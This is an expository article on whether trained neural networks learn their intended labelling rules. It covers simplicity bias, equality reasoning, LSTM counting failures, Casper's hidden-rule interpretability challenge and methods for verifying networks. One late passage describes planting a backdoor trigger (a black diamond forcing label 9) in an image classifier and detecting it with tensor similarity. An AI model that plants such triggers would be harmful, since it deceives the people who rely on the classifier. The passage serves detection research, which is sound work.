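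Examples that contradict a shortcut can also change which rule a network learns. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that these examples gain influence once the network has fitted the others. Suppose the shortcut produces a logit of 6 toward the correct answer on examples that fit it, and a logit of 6 toward the wrong answer on examples that contradict it. With the cross-entropy loss, one contradictory example then contributes about as much gradient as 400 of the others. According to the paper, this can be enough to overcome the simplicity bias in networks capable of learning the intended rule.

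The strength of the simplicity bias also depends on the architecture. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work in which the bias appears before any training and ReLUs seem critical to it. Its researchers trained the activation functions too, and found tasks for which the bias of ReLU networks is not the best one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise treats the bias as more useful for some types of image task than for others.

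### Whether two symbols are the same

The rule "these two symbols are the same" is an indicator function. To learn it from a few symbols, a network must use only the relation between the two symbols in a pair. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) represented each symbol by a vector of d random normal numbers. They trained networks on pairs drawn from a set of L symbols, with the same symbol twice in half of the pairs, and tested them on pairs of new symbols.

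They first built a solution by hand with four ReLUs. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the entries in the two vectors, its logit is

|s₁ + s₂| − ρ|s₁ − s₂|,

where ρ is a positive number. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs. For equal symbols the second term is zero and the logit is positive, so the answer is correct. For different random symbols, the network is correct with probability (2/π) arctan ρ. This is 50 per cent for ρ = 1, about 94 per cent for ρ = 10 and 99.4 per cent for ρ = 100.

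The hand-built network is therefore accurate but not exact. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum, so the network classifies them as equal for every ρ. No continuous logit that is positive on all equal pairs can be exact, because it must also be positive on pairs that differ by a small enough amount.

The trained networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 to 4,096 ReLUs and no biases. The researchers divided each network's output by a number γ, which determined how much the hidden weights changed. In lazy training, γ was 0.00001, so a slight change in the weights was enough to fit the data. In rich training, γ was 1, and the hidden weights had to change substantially.

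Rich training produced weights like those in the hand-built network. Each hidden unit has one set of weights for the first symbol and another for the second. The two sets pointed in the same direction in units that counted towards "same" and in opposite directions in units that counted towards "different". The weights towards "different" were also larger overall, as the hand-built network requires.

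Tong and Pehlevan derived an approximate formula for the accuracy of richly trained networks on new symbols. For L of at least 3, it is

½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L)/(13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the same normal probability as in the estimates for the spheres. For L = 2, the prediction is 75 per cent.

| Training symbols | Predicted accuracy on new symbols |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 90.8% |
| 4 | 94.9% |
| 5 | 97.5% |
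| 10 | 99.99% |

The formula matched the simulations closely. It does not include the dimension d, and the accuracy of the richly trained networks did not depend on d either. The derivation gives a ρ of only about 1.5, at which the four-unit network would be 63 per cent accurate on different pairs. The trained network does better because its units combine many directions, so chance agreements along any one direction matter less.

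Lazy training needed far more symbols, often hundreds or thousands. A lazy network can still use the fact that s₁ + s₂ has twice the variance when the two symbols are equal. Tong and Pehlevan proved that its error is at most of order exp(−L/d²), so the number of symbols needed for a given accuracy grows at worst with the square of the dimension. Their simulations were consistent with this growth.

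The evidence for rich training is partly heuristic. The formula treats the network as independent random processes, and the accompanying theorem about weight directions replaces ReLUs with squares. The reported accuracies are also favourable to every network, because each is the best test accuracy reached at any point in training.

Rich training also did better on two sets of drawn patterns, including one in which a shape and its rotated copy counted as the same. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the network had to decide whether two photographs belonged to the same class. Richer training generally helped there too, but the network with γ = 1 did worst, perhaps because it overfitted.

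### Numbers beyond the training range

With one real input, the omitted region may simply be everything above the largest training example. Suppose the intended rule is x ≥ 0.5, the training inputs lie in [0, 1] and the network computes

logit = (x − 0.5) − 3ReLU(x − 0.9).

Up to 0.9, the logit is x − 0.5, which has the correct sign. Above 0.9 it is 2.2 − 2x, which falls to 0.2 at x = 1 and reaches zero at x = 1.1. The network therefore misclassifies every number above 1.1, but testing every number in the training range, [0, 1], would not reveal the error because the network classifies them all correctly.

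The output of a ReLU network with one input is a straight line beyond the last kink. If that line slopes downward, the answer eventually becomes no and stays no for all larger inputs. The limits on the number of kinks described earlier allow this, because it takes only one extra kink.

Dead neurons create a further risk, because a unit that is inactive on all the training data may be active on inputs outside it. A unit with its kink at x = 2 and a positive incoming weight keeps its starting weights during training on [0, 1] without weight decay, but it affects the logit above 2. For example, adding −20ReLU(x − 2) to the logit 10(x − 0.5) changes nothing below 2 but makes every answer above 3.5 wrong. Weight decay would gradually shrink this term.

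The ten-parameter network that compares two numbers cannot fail in this way. It has no biases, so scaling up both inputs together does not change its answer, which is correct for a comparison.

### Longer strings

*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) points out that training inputs have a maximum length, however densely one samples, so there are always longer sequences outside the training data. A standard test uses strings of n a's followed by n b's. To recognise them, a recurrent network has to compare the two counts, and the string should end exactly when the difference reaches zero.

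*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compared a hand-built and a trained network on this task. Both were LSTMs, recurrent networks that update a memory through gates, with three hidden units. The hand-built network adds 1 to its memory for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and it gives the correct next-symbol probabilities for every n.

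The researchers trained networks with 3,360 combinations of settings, including different training set sizes, penalties and random starts, and chose the network with the lowest loss on a validation set. Its training set contained 950 strings with n up to 21, and its validation set the strings with n from 22 to 71. The network was correct for every n up to 72 and failed at 73, where it began to accept strings with one b too few. Since the researchers used the validation strings both to stop training and to choose the network, its success up to about n = 71 may partly reflect the selection.

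The network had learned to count, but one component of its memory drifted slightly below zero towards the end of the string. A simple model shows how such a fault can remain hidden. Suppose the memory loses a fraction ε of its value at every step before adding or subtracting 1. After n a's and n − 1 b's, it should be 1, but it is

1 − (n² − 1)ε.

With ε = 0.0001, this value is 0.96 for n = 21. It falls below one half at n = 71, where a network that rounded it would end the string too early.

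An ordinary random test would almost never find the fault. In the training distribution, n grows by one with probability 0.7 at each step, so it reaches 73 in only about one in 200 billion strings. The average error on that distribution is therefore negligible, even though the network still fails on some strings. In an earlier study that Lan and colleagues cite, trained LSTMs failed on such strings from n = 256.

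### When the exact solution does not minimise the loss

More training would not necessarily have removed the drift. The hand-built network and the best trained network both had a training loss of about 0.358. A network trained without early stopping or penalties had a lower loss, 0.357, but was only 65 per cent accurate on the predictable symbols in strings up to n = 1,500, compared with 77 per cent for the best trained network and 100 per cent for the hand-built one.

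An exact network can have a higher training loss than a faulty one because the training sample is finite. The hand-built network gives the true probability that a string continues, but the observed frequencies in 950 strings differ slightly from the true ones. A network that fits the observed frequencies has a lower loss. Minimizing the training loss can therefore lead away from the exact rule, as with the quadratic network on the spheres.

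Penalties on weight size made the mismatch worse. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 to keep its gates fully open or shut. With a small penalty on squared weights, its total loss was about 37,200, compared with 42 for the best trained network. In a 2023 study cited by Lan and colleagues, El-Naggar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in simpler recurrent ReLU networks, where the weights that count exactly do not minimize the usual losses.

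Lan and colleagues propose measuring weights by description length instead of size. They write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator in bits. The weight 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.337, or 337/1000, takes 41. The penalty is therefore lower for large round numbers than for small, very specific ones.

The hand-built network had a description-length score of about 3,920 and the best trained network about 5,880, where lower is better. When the hand-built network's weights were varied along two random directions, the original weights had the lowest score, while penalties on weight size favoured other, less accurate networks. Two directions cover very little of the space of possible weights, so a faulty network with an even better score could exist elsewhere.

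Gradient descent cannot use this score directly, because a slight change in a weight makes the length of its description as a fraction jump. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) used an evolutionary search that changed both the weights and the structure of the networks. It found small networks for equal counts of two or three symbols, addition and several related tasks. The networks were simple enough for the researchers to prove many of them correct on input sequences of any length.

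## Recovering a hidden labelling rule from a transformer

In the cases so far, the researchers examining a network already knew the rule behind its labels. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two trained networks but kept the labelling rules secret. Others had to recover each rule as a short program and explain how the network worked. Casper writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that much earlier work had explained networks the researchers picked themselves, and that he wanted a test they could not choose.

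The first network labelled pictures of handwritten digits by their pixel distance from one particular image. The label was 1 for small and large distances and 0 for medium ones. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn recovered this rule. They explained much of the second network but did not find its rule.

The second network was a single-layer transformer. It took two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and output yes or no. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. It classified 98.6 per cent of all pairs correctly and got about 180 wrong.

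### The secret rule

Casper later published the rule, which computes a score for each pair:

1. Start at 0, and add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Compute x^1.5, drop the decimals and find the remainder on division by 8. Add this remainder minus 5.
4. If the score is now below −3 and y < 133 − x, add 5.5.

The answer is no if the final score is negative and yes otherwise.

For x = 16, x^1.5 is 64 and the remainder is 0, so the third step adds −5. When y is 0 or 1, the score is −7 before the last step and −1.5 after it, so the answer is no. When y is between 2 and 48, the first condition also holds, and the last step raises the score from −4 to 1.5, so the answer is yes. When y is 49 or more, the second condition fails, the score is −2, and the last step does not apply, so the answer is no. With x fixed at 16, the rule is therefore an interval rule on y with cut-offs at 1.5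 and 48.5.

Each value of x gives a row of 113 answers, and every row follows one of six patterns. The remainder and the size of x together determine which:

| Remainder | Rows 1–39 | Rows 47–62 | Rows 63–112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no, yes, no | no, yes, no | all no |
| 1 | all no | no, yes, no | all no |
| 2 or 3 | yes, no, yes | yes, no | yes, no |
| 4 | no, yes | all no | all no |
| 5 or 6 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
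| 7 | all yes | all yes | all yes |

Row 0 and rows 40 to 46 do not fit these columns, but their patterns are among the same six. Across all rows, 43 have a single answer, 50 switch once and 20 switch twice, for a total of 90 switches.

The labels do not fully determine the program. The score is a whole number before the last step, so replacing 5.5 with any number from 5 up to but not including 6 leaves every label unchanged. At best, an analyst could recover a program that gives the same labels.

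### The first analysis: two conditions and four lists

The transformer stores a vector of 128 numbers for each integer. The input doesn't encode the fact that 40 lies between 39 and 41, so the transformer has to learn any such order from the examples. Eight attention heads copy information about x and y to a third position. Each head takes a weighted average of the positions, with weights that depend on the pair. A hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs then processes the result.

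Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced each head's weights with their averages over all pairs. The simplified network gave the same answer as the original for 92.9 per cent of pairs. The vector at the third position was now a constant plus one contribution from x and another from y. Two directions in this vector accounted for most of the answers, which were yes when

a₁(x) + b₁(y) > t₁ and a₂(x) + b₂(y) > t₂.

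Here t₁ and t₂ are cut-offs, and the other four symbols are lists with one entry per integer. These conditions reproduced 97.9 per cent of the simplified network's answers and 91.5 per cent of the original's. The hidden layer mainly combined the two conditions, like an AND gate.

They also tested the account on the full network by replacing the internal values that should not matter with values from other pairs. Accuracy fell from 98.6 to 94.1 per cent, so the network still behaved mostly as before.

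The lists showed no sign of the equations. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised the training data in compressed form and interpolated to label most of the other pairs. They therefore considered it intractable to recover the original program from the network. Casper accepted this as a solution, but marked it with an asterisk. He took the result as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn programs.

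The figure of 92.9 per cent is only about 8 percentage points above a simple baseline. A table that stores only the more common answer in each row, and ignores y, agrees with the intended rule on about 85 per cent of pairs. Averaging the attention also raised the error rate from 1.4 to 7.3 per cent, so the part that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn removed mattered for most of the pairs that are hard to get right.

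### The second analysis: neurons that build rows

Rick Goldstein, an independent researcher, began with the published rule and looked for its row patterns inside the network. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a 2023 post, he describes a simpler procedure that looks up the pattern for row x, compares y with that row's cut-offs, and gives the same labels. For row 30, the label is no for y up to 20 and yes from 21, so the cut-off is 20.5. One ReLU could compute roughly y − 20.5 and raise the logit when y is above the cut-off, and another could compute 20.5 − y and lower the logit when y is below it.

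He found hidden units with roughly these roles:

| Neuron | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|
| 78 | raises it across whole rows |
| 632 | raises it on the right of some rows |
| 397 | lowers it on the left of some rows |
| 877 | lowers it on the right of some rows |

Combining such effects can produce all six patterns. For "no, yes, no", a neuron like 78 raises the logit across the whole row, and neurons like 397 and 877 lower it by more at the two ends. Most of the other neurons with large effects fell into the same four groups. A small fifth group raised the logit on the left.

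Goldstein then added up the effects of only these four neurons, leaving out the other 1,020, the direct path around the hidden layer and the output bias. The sign of the sum matched the full network's answer for 98.7 per cent of pairs. However, he chose these four deliberately from about 46 billion possible sets of four, and they did badly on rows with two switches.

His results for attention are harder to reconcile with the first analysis. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected the variation in attention to be essentially noise. Goldstein averaged the weights of some heads and left the others unchanged:

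| Heads left unchanged | Agreement with the full network |
|---|---|
| none | 92.9% |
| head 2 | 97.1% |
| head 4 | 95.4% |
| heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

Two of the eight heads therefore account for most of the loss. After the attention layer, a linear classifier could recover x perfectly but y only 78 per cent of the time. Goldstein suggested that these two heads, mainly head 2, carry a noisy version of y. But the table does not rule out the earlier explanation, because removing random variation in attention would also cause errors if later weights had learned to correct for it.

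### A hand-built version

In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, Goldstein (2023) checked that his procedure could work by writing the weights of a smaller transformer that matches the intended rule on every pair. It has two attention heads and 26 hidden units. One head copies y and the other copies a set of cut-offs for row x. In row 40, for example, the stored cut-off is 64.5, so y − 64.5 is negative when y is 64 or less and positive when y is 65 or more.

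The first version he built mislabelled some pairs, which showed that the hypothesis was incomplete. He had to treat a stretch that ends at another switch differently from one that runs to the end of the row.

The comparison with the trained network was also mixed. A linear classifier applied to the trained network's state after attention predicted 85.2 per cent of that network's answers. The figure was 75.5 per cent for the hand-built network and 84.0 per cent after Goldstein changed how it combined x and y. These experiments made him slightly less confident in his account. The hand-built network proves that a transformer can use row cut-offs, but not that the trained network does.

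### Where the learned rule missed

The trained network made no errors on rows with a single answer, some on rows with one switch, and usually more on rows with two. There were about 180 errors and 90 switches, so the average switch was off by about two positions.

Simple interpolation within each row would have done better than the network. A learner using this method would see a random half of a row and place each switch midway between the nearest examples on either side. On average, one unseen pair lies between the switch and the nearest example on each side, and the midpoint misses by two thirds of a position. Over 90 switches, the learner would make about 60 errors, a third of the network's total. Interpolation between rows would often fail, because neighbouring rows can have unrelated patterns. "Interpolating from nearby points" therefore only loosely describes what this network does.

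Casper noticed that the errors seemed to occur only near curved parts of the boundary, and considered this unexplained. Part of the reason is that most of the boundary is curved. The first two conditions in the rule produce curves and account for 74 of the 90 switches, and the straight line x + y = 133 accounts for the other 16. If all switches were equally hard, about 18 per cent of the errors would still lie along the line. Curvature alone should not make a boundary harder to represent, since the network can store a separate cut-off for each row.

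Goldstein thinks the errors occur because the network never fully learned to count in y. The contribution of y to a neuron should rise or fall steadily as y increases, but in the trained network it does so only roughly. These small irregularities change the answer only when y is close to a cut-off. When he added noise to the y values in his hand-built network, errors appeared near the boundaries, but some were in places where the trained network had none.

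### Whether both readings can hold

The two analyses overlap more than their conclusions suggest. In the first, fixing x turns a₁(x) + b₁(y) > t₁ into a cut-off on b₁(y), and the cut-off differs from row to row. If b₁ and b₂ each rose or fell steadily with y, the two conditions would give each row up to two switches, much as Goldstein describes. They could not give "yes, no, yes", because a condition that held at both ends of a row would also hold in between. Only nine of the 113 rows have that pattern, so a two-condition account can miss it and still score well.

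In a comment on his own post, Goldstein suggested that interpolation and a coherent algorithm can coexist. The network might have a real algorithm for row patterns and use pattern matching to place the cut-offs approximately. This fits the evidence better than interpolation or an algorithm alone. A network that had learned the whole program would not misplace its switches by two positions, and a purely local interpolator would not need units that act on similar parts of many rows.

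The main weakness of the combined account is that the six patterns are in the labels, so any accurate classifier has to reproduce them. Perfect answers on single-answer rows therefore do not show that the network represents "all yes" as a pattern. Only the neurons and attention heads can provide evidence of that, and Goldstein had the published curves drawn over his plots when he interpreted them.

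High agreement scores also cannot establish which account of a network is correct. In the small XOR network from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 85 subnetworks each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations per subnetwork. Goldstein pointed out that if his account is right and the earlier one is wrong, the replacement test used to support the earlier account failed to detect the error.

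Some small transformers are clear counterexamples to Casper's wider conclusion, that networks mostly interpolate. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated trained transformers into the programming language RASP and removed every line that made little difference. The program for finding the most frequent character in a string shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. On eight algorithmic tasks, some networks could handle strings longer than those in training, and the method worked on networks for all eight. It failed on the three tasks where no network could handle longer strings.

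Some of the extracted programs still contain learned tables. In the sorting program, a table of weights favours the smallest number above the current one. Programs and stored values can therefore coexist, as Goldstein proposed. Casper's task is less suited to a short program, because a transformer has no simple operation for the remainder of x^1.5.

### Tests that would separate the readings

Goldstein proposed training the network for longer, with smaller batches or on all 12,769 pairs, to see whether the contributions of x and y become smoother. Longer training on the same half of the pairs would be more informative, because a network trained on every pair could memorise every cut-off.

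A sharper test would train on only a few pairs from some rows. If training included one pair in ten from a row, a learner that placed each switch midway between examples would be off by almost five positions on average. A network that had learned the curves could use other rows to place the switch more accurately. It could also work out where the row belongs, because each integer has the same vector whether it appears as x or y, and the row's integer would still appear as y in other rows.

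Another check is to repeat Goldstein's analysis with curves from a false rule. If neurons seem to fit those curves just as well, their match with the real curves is weak evidence. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, used a similar control when testing whether the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 could identify what an image classifier does from its weights. After Ahmed reordered the classifier's outputs, Claude still grouped the vehicle classes correctly, but it got every name wrong because it relied on its prior knowledge of the dataset's usual order.

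A stricter standard is to turn each explanation into a proof that the network reaches some minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this standard favours explanations that give a tight bound with little computation. For Casper's network, checking all 12,769 pairs gives the exact accuracy, so a useful explanation would have to prove a bound close to that figure with fewer calculations. If the contribution of y to a neuron rose steadily with y, a proof could find the point in each row where the neuron becomes active and skip the other values. Irregular contributions would require many more checks, so the number of checks would measure how much of the row algorithm the network implements.

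This approach has helped with a similar dispute. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) combined earlier, incomplete accounts of networks trained to compose elements of a mathematical group, such as rotations. Proofs based on the new account gave accuracy bounds for a large share of the networks. The proofs failed for the others, many of which did not fit the account.

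## Methods for checking a network against its rule

Casper could find every error in his transformer by running it on all 12,769 pairs. A rule on 20 yes-or-no inputs can be checked the same way, because it has only about a million cases. But a rule on 50 yes-or-no inputs has about 10¹⁵ cases, and a rule on real numbers has infinitely many. For these rules, researchers have to choose among methods that prove different things.

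| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A network to run, an input distribution, correct labels | A count of errors | An upper limit on the average error, at a stated confidence |
| Exact verification | The weights, a formula for the intended rule, a range of inputs | A proof of agreement or an input where the rules disagree | Agreement on every input in the range |
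| Reading the weights | The weights and a guess about their structure | A formula or circuit | Nothing until someone checks the formula against the network |
| Intervening on units | A network whose internal values one can replace | A set of units that carries some variable | That the set is enough for a stated share of interventions |
| Asking a language model | The weights, as text or as a file | A description, a program or a certificate | Only what a separate check confirms |

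### Sampling and plotting

If a network errs on a share p of inputs, the probability that it answers N independent random inputs correctly is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, because ln 20 is about 3. A network that makes no errors on N samples therefore has an error rate below about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 samples, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. The ten-parameter network errs on one pair in 13,000, so a 95 per cent chance of finding an error requires about 39,000 random pairs. ARC's mechanistic estimates, which use only the weights, are an attempt to find such rates with less computation.

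The 3/N limit applies only to a network that the researcher chose before drawing the sample, and only to the distribution the sample came from. Suppose someone trains 1,000 networks, each with an error rate of exactly 3/N, and tests them all on N random inputs. About 50 will make no errors by luck, and a researcher who reports only those will make the method look better than it is.

Errors that make up less than 3/N of the inputs can still lie anywhere, including close to almost every typical input, so this bound does not limit the worst case. On the two spheres, errors did lie that close, and only a search along the data surface found them.

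With one or two inputs, plotting the network's answers over a grid shows whether the boundary is displaced or bent. A grid can miss any region narrower than its spacing, and its size grows quickly with the number of inputs. At 100 points per input, two inputs need 10,000 points and five need ten billion. Plotting a two-dimensional slice through a larger space takes little compute but can mislead. Random slices of the sphere network, for example, showed a nearly perfect circle despite the network's errors.

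Bisection locates a single cut-off more precisely than a grid. It starts with two numbers that get different answers, tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still get different answers. If a network answers no at 2 and yes at 4, twenty tests locate a switch to within two millionths. The tests do not show whether there are other switches between 2 and 4.

Samples can prove more when the weights limit how fast the logit changes. In a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, the slope never exceeds the sum of |wv| over all units, where w is a unit's incoming weight and v its outgoing one. Suppose this sum is 10 and the grid spacing is 0.001. If two neighbouring grid points have logits of the same sign, both with magnitude above 0.005, the logit cannot reach zero between them. If every neighbouring pair in a stretch of the grid meets this condition, the network gives the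 same answer for every input in that stretch. The proof always leaves a gap around the cut-off, where the logit has to be small.

### Enumerating linear regions

A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active, so one can check it region by region. The pattern of active and inactive units gives the linear inequalities that define a region and a linear formula for the logit inside it. If the intended rule is also linear, any input in the region on which the network and the rule disagree satisfies those inequalities and a few more linear ones. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, quickly finds such an input or shows that none exists. In the analysis of the ten-parameter network, six regions were checked by hand.

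The obstacle is the number of regions. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLUs, each unit switches on or off along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide the space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

| Hidden units | 1 input | 2 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
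| 1,000 | 1,001 | 500,501 | 2.7 × 10²³ |

The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth, even in a network with a single input. The function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a copy of itself gives two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Twenty layers with two ReLUs each therefore produce more than a million linear pieces, whereas one hidden layer of 40 ReLUs produces at most 41. Trained networks can have far fewer pieces than the maximum, as in the theorem that limits them to 32r + 67 for a rule with r switches.

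### Solvers

A solver can search for an allowed input on which the network and the intended rule disagree. It treats every ReLU as a choice between two linear cases, active or inactive, and can rule out many regions at once.

A solver can check the two-ReLU network from the forward-pass example, whose logit is 2h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5, by searching for an input with x₂ > x₁ and a negative logit. When x₂ > x₁, the first unit is active and the second is inactive, so the logit is 2(x₂ − x₁) − 0.5. A difference of 0.2 satisfies both conditions, and the solver returns a counterexample such as (1, 1.2). If the output bias is 0 instead, a counterexample would need x₂ − x₁ to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. An input with x₂ < x₁ and a positive logit is impossible for the same reason, so the network agrees with the rule whenever x₁ ≠ x₂.

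A solver can also check a weaker claim. With the bias at −0.5, it can prove that the network is right whenever the two numbers differ by at least 0.3, which may be all someone needs to know.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, but bounds on the inputs often determine the state of many units in advance. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.1) is always active. *WEBench*, the benchmark introduced in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, includes two photo classifiers that share non-negative features and have 128 hidden ReLUs each. In each classifier, about 110 of these ReLUs have no negative weights or bias, so they are active on every photograph. That leaves about 18 undecided units per classifier and at most 262,144 combinations, instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸.

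No known method can check every ReLU network quickly. A ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula on inputs of 0 and 1, so checking whether a network ever outputs yes is at least as hard as checking whether a formula has a solution. Every known algorithm for that problem takes exponential time on some formulas. A solver may therefore run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

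A proof covers only the property the researcher specified. The LSTM that recognised equal numbers of a's and b's up to n = 72 would pass a check of all valid strings in that range and still fail at n = 73. Comparisons and intervals have linear boundaries, but the length rule's boundary is a circle, so checking it requires either a solver that can handle squares or a polygon that approximates the circle and leaves a thin ring unproved. If the solver assumes exact arithmetic, rounding errors on the computer that runs the network may still turn a tiny positive logit negative.

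### An exact test for polynomial networks

Algebra can show whether two networks compute the same function if they are built from multiplication instead of ReLUs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) study layers in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. Each layer computes a quadratic polynomial, and a stack of layers computes one of higher degree. Two such networks compute the same function exactly when the coefficients of their polynomials match.

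Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. For example, the product x₁x₂ can appear in a table of coefficients as a 1 in row 1, column 2, or as one half there and one half in row 2, column 1. Averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal removes the difference. The researchers' measure, tensor similarity, does the equivalent for a whole network, working layer by layer to avoid writing out all the coefficients. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's.

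This measure is stricter than agreement on yes-or-no answers. For example, the logits x − 3 and (x − 3)(x² + 1) have the same sign everywhere, but neither is a constant multiple of the other. A value slightly below 1 is hard to interpret because the measure averages over normally distributed inputs, so it does not limit the worst-case difference.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a backdoor: any image with a small black diamond got the label 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary images does not reveal this change, because none of them contains the diamond. Tensor similarity detected it without using any images and traced it to the output for 9. The quadratic network trained on two spheres belongs to the same class of networks, and counting its out-of-range coefficients was also an exact test. The method does not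 apply to ReLU networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues think that standard networks have no measure that is independent of data, gives the same result for equivalent weights and takes little compute.

### Reading weights by sign

The remaining methods aim to describe how the network computes its answers. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reduces each weight to its sign (positive, negative or zero) and looks for repeated patterns. It studies networks that learn Boolean formulae, such as "x₃ and x₆, or x₂ and x₄".

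Their hypothesis is that a network gives each AND in the formula its own small set of neurons, which they call a code. A neuron in the code for x₃ AND x₆ receives positive weights from both inputs and computes something like ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. In the paper's hand-built example, the code for this pair consists of neurons 4 and 10. Suppose that x₂ AND x₄ uses neurons 10 and 12. The signs of the incoming weights are then:

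| Neuron | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | + | 0 | + |
| 10 | + | + | + | + |
| 12 | + | 0 | + | 0 |

A reader can decode the table by finding columns with the same pattern. The columns for x₃ and x₆ match, and so do those for x₂ and x₄, so the reader can identify the two ANDs without running the network.

The shared neuron causes interference. If x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 1 and x₆ is 0, neuron 10 outputs 2 and neuron 4 outputs 0. Their total is 2, the same as when only x₃ and x₆ are 1, so a unit that adds up the code for x₃ AND x₆ would wrongly detect it. Such false detections matter less with longer codes that overlap little.

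Adler and colleagues found these patterns in trained networks much more often than expected by chance, and saw them form gradually during training. For formulae that join several ANDs of plain inputs with OR, they extracted the full set of codes from the weights. They explain that accuracy breaks down when a formula gets too large for the network because there is no room left for codes with little overlap, and the networks did not seem to learn any other method. Most of their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer, and they describe their results on more complex networks as limited.

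The signs of a network's weights and biases don't determine which threshold rule it computes. A unit with two weights of 1 computes OR with a bias of −0.5 and AND with a bias of −1.5, although its signs are the same in both cases. The trained ten-parameter network also has the same signs as ARC's error-free version, but it still makes errors. Signs can suggest a formula, but confirming it requires the actual numbers.

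### The AND of every pair

The expected structure may also be the wrong one. For example, a network may have to compute the AND of every pair among m inputs, when at most a few inputs are 1 at a time. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and the network may have far fewer hidden neurons than that. In 2024, Hänni and colleagues constructed a solution by hand in which each neuron is connected to only a small random selection of inputs. These sparse connections keep unrelated inputs from interfering, which makes it possible to prove a limit on the error.

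In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on this problem, usually with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden ReLUs and exactly three inputs on at a time. Every neuron had a substantial weight from every input, so the networks had not learned the sparse solution. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. About three quarters of the weights had the positive value, and the two values were arranged in no recognisable order.

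For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to these weights. Neurons in class A have the positive weight for both inputs, those in B1 only for the first, those in B2 only for the second, and those in C for neither. The table shows the outputs for each class with a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off.

| Class | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
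|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. Without the ReLUs it would always be zero, since A and C together contain the same weights as B1 and B2 together. Any nonzero value therefore comes from a ReLU replacing a negative sum with zero.

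If the weights are independent, 56 per cent of the neurons belong to class A, 19 per cent to each B class and 6 per cent to class C. The paper gives the share of class C as p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive weights, but it must be (1 − p)² for the four shares to add up to 1. A neuron's class depends on the pair, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs.

When a third input is on, it adds 0.1 to some neurons and −0.25 to others. The output layer reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons. In Newgas's approximate analysis, the noise variance in the dense circuit grows as s²/d, where s is the number of inputs that are on and d is the number of neurons. Putting the sparse construction's share of connections into the corresponding formula gives s/(√d log²m). Quadrupling the number of neurons divides the variance by four in the dense circuit but only by about two in the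 sparse one, though the variance grows more slowly in the sparse circuit as more inputs turn on.

This argument concerns networks larger than the trained ones. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the construction's formula for the share of non-zero weights, log²m/√d, gives about 0.67 with natural logarithms, which is hardly sparse. The analysis also compares finished circuits and does not explain why training leads to the dense one. But the dense circuit appeared over a wide range of sizes, even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron. It disappeared when too many inputs were on. In networks with 100 inputs, it began to disappear when about ten were on, and some networks then merely output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

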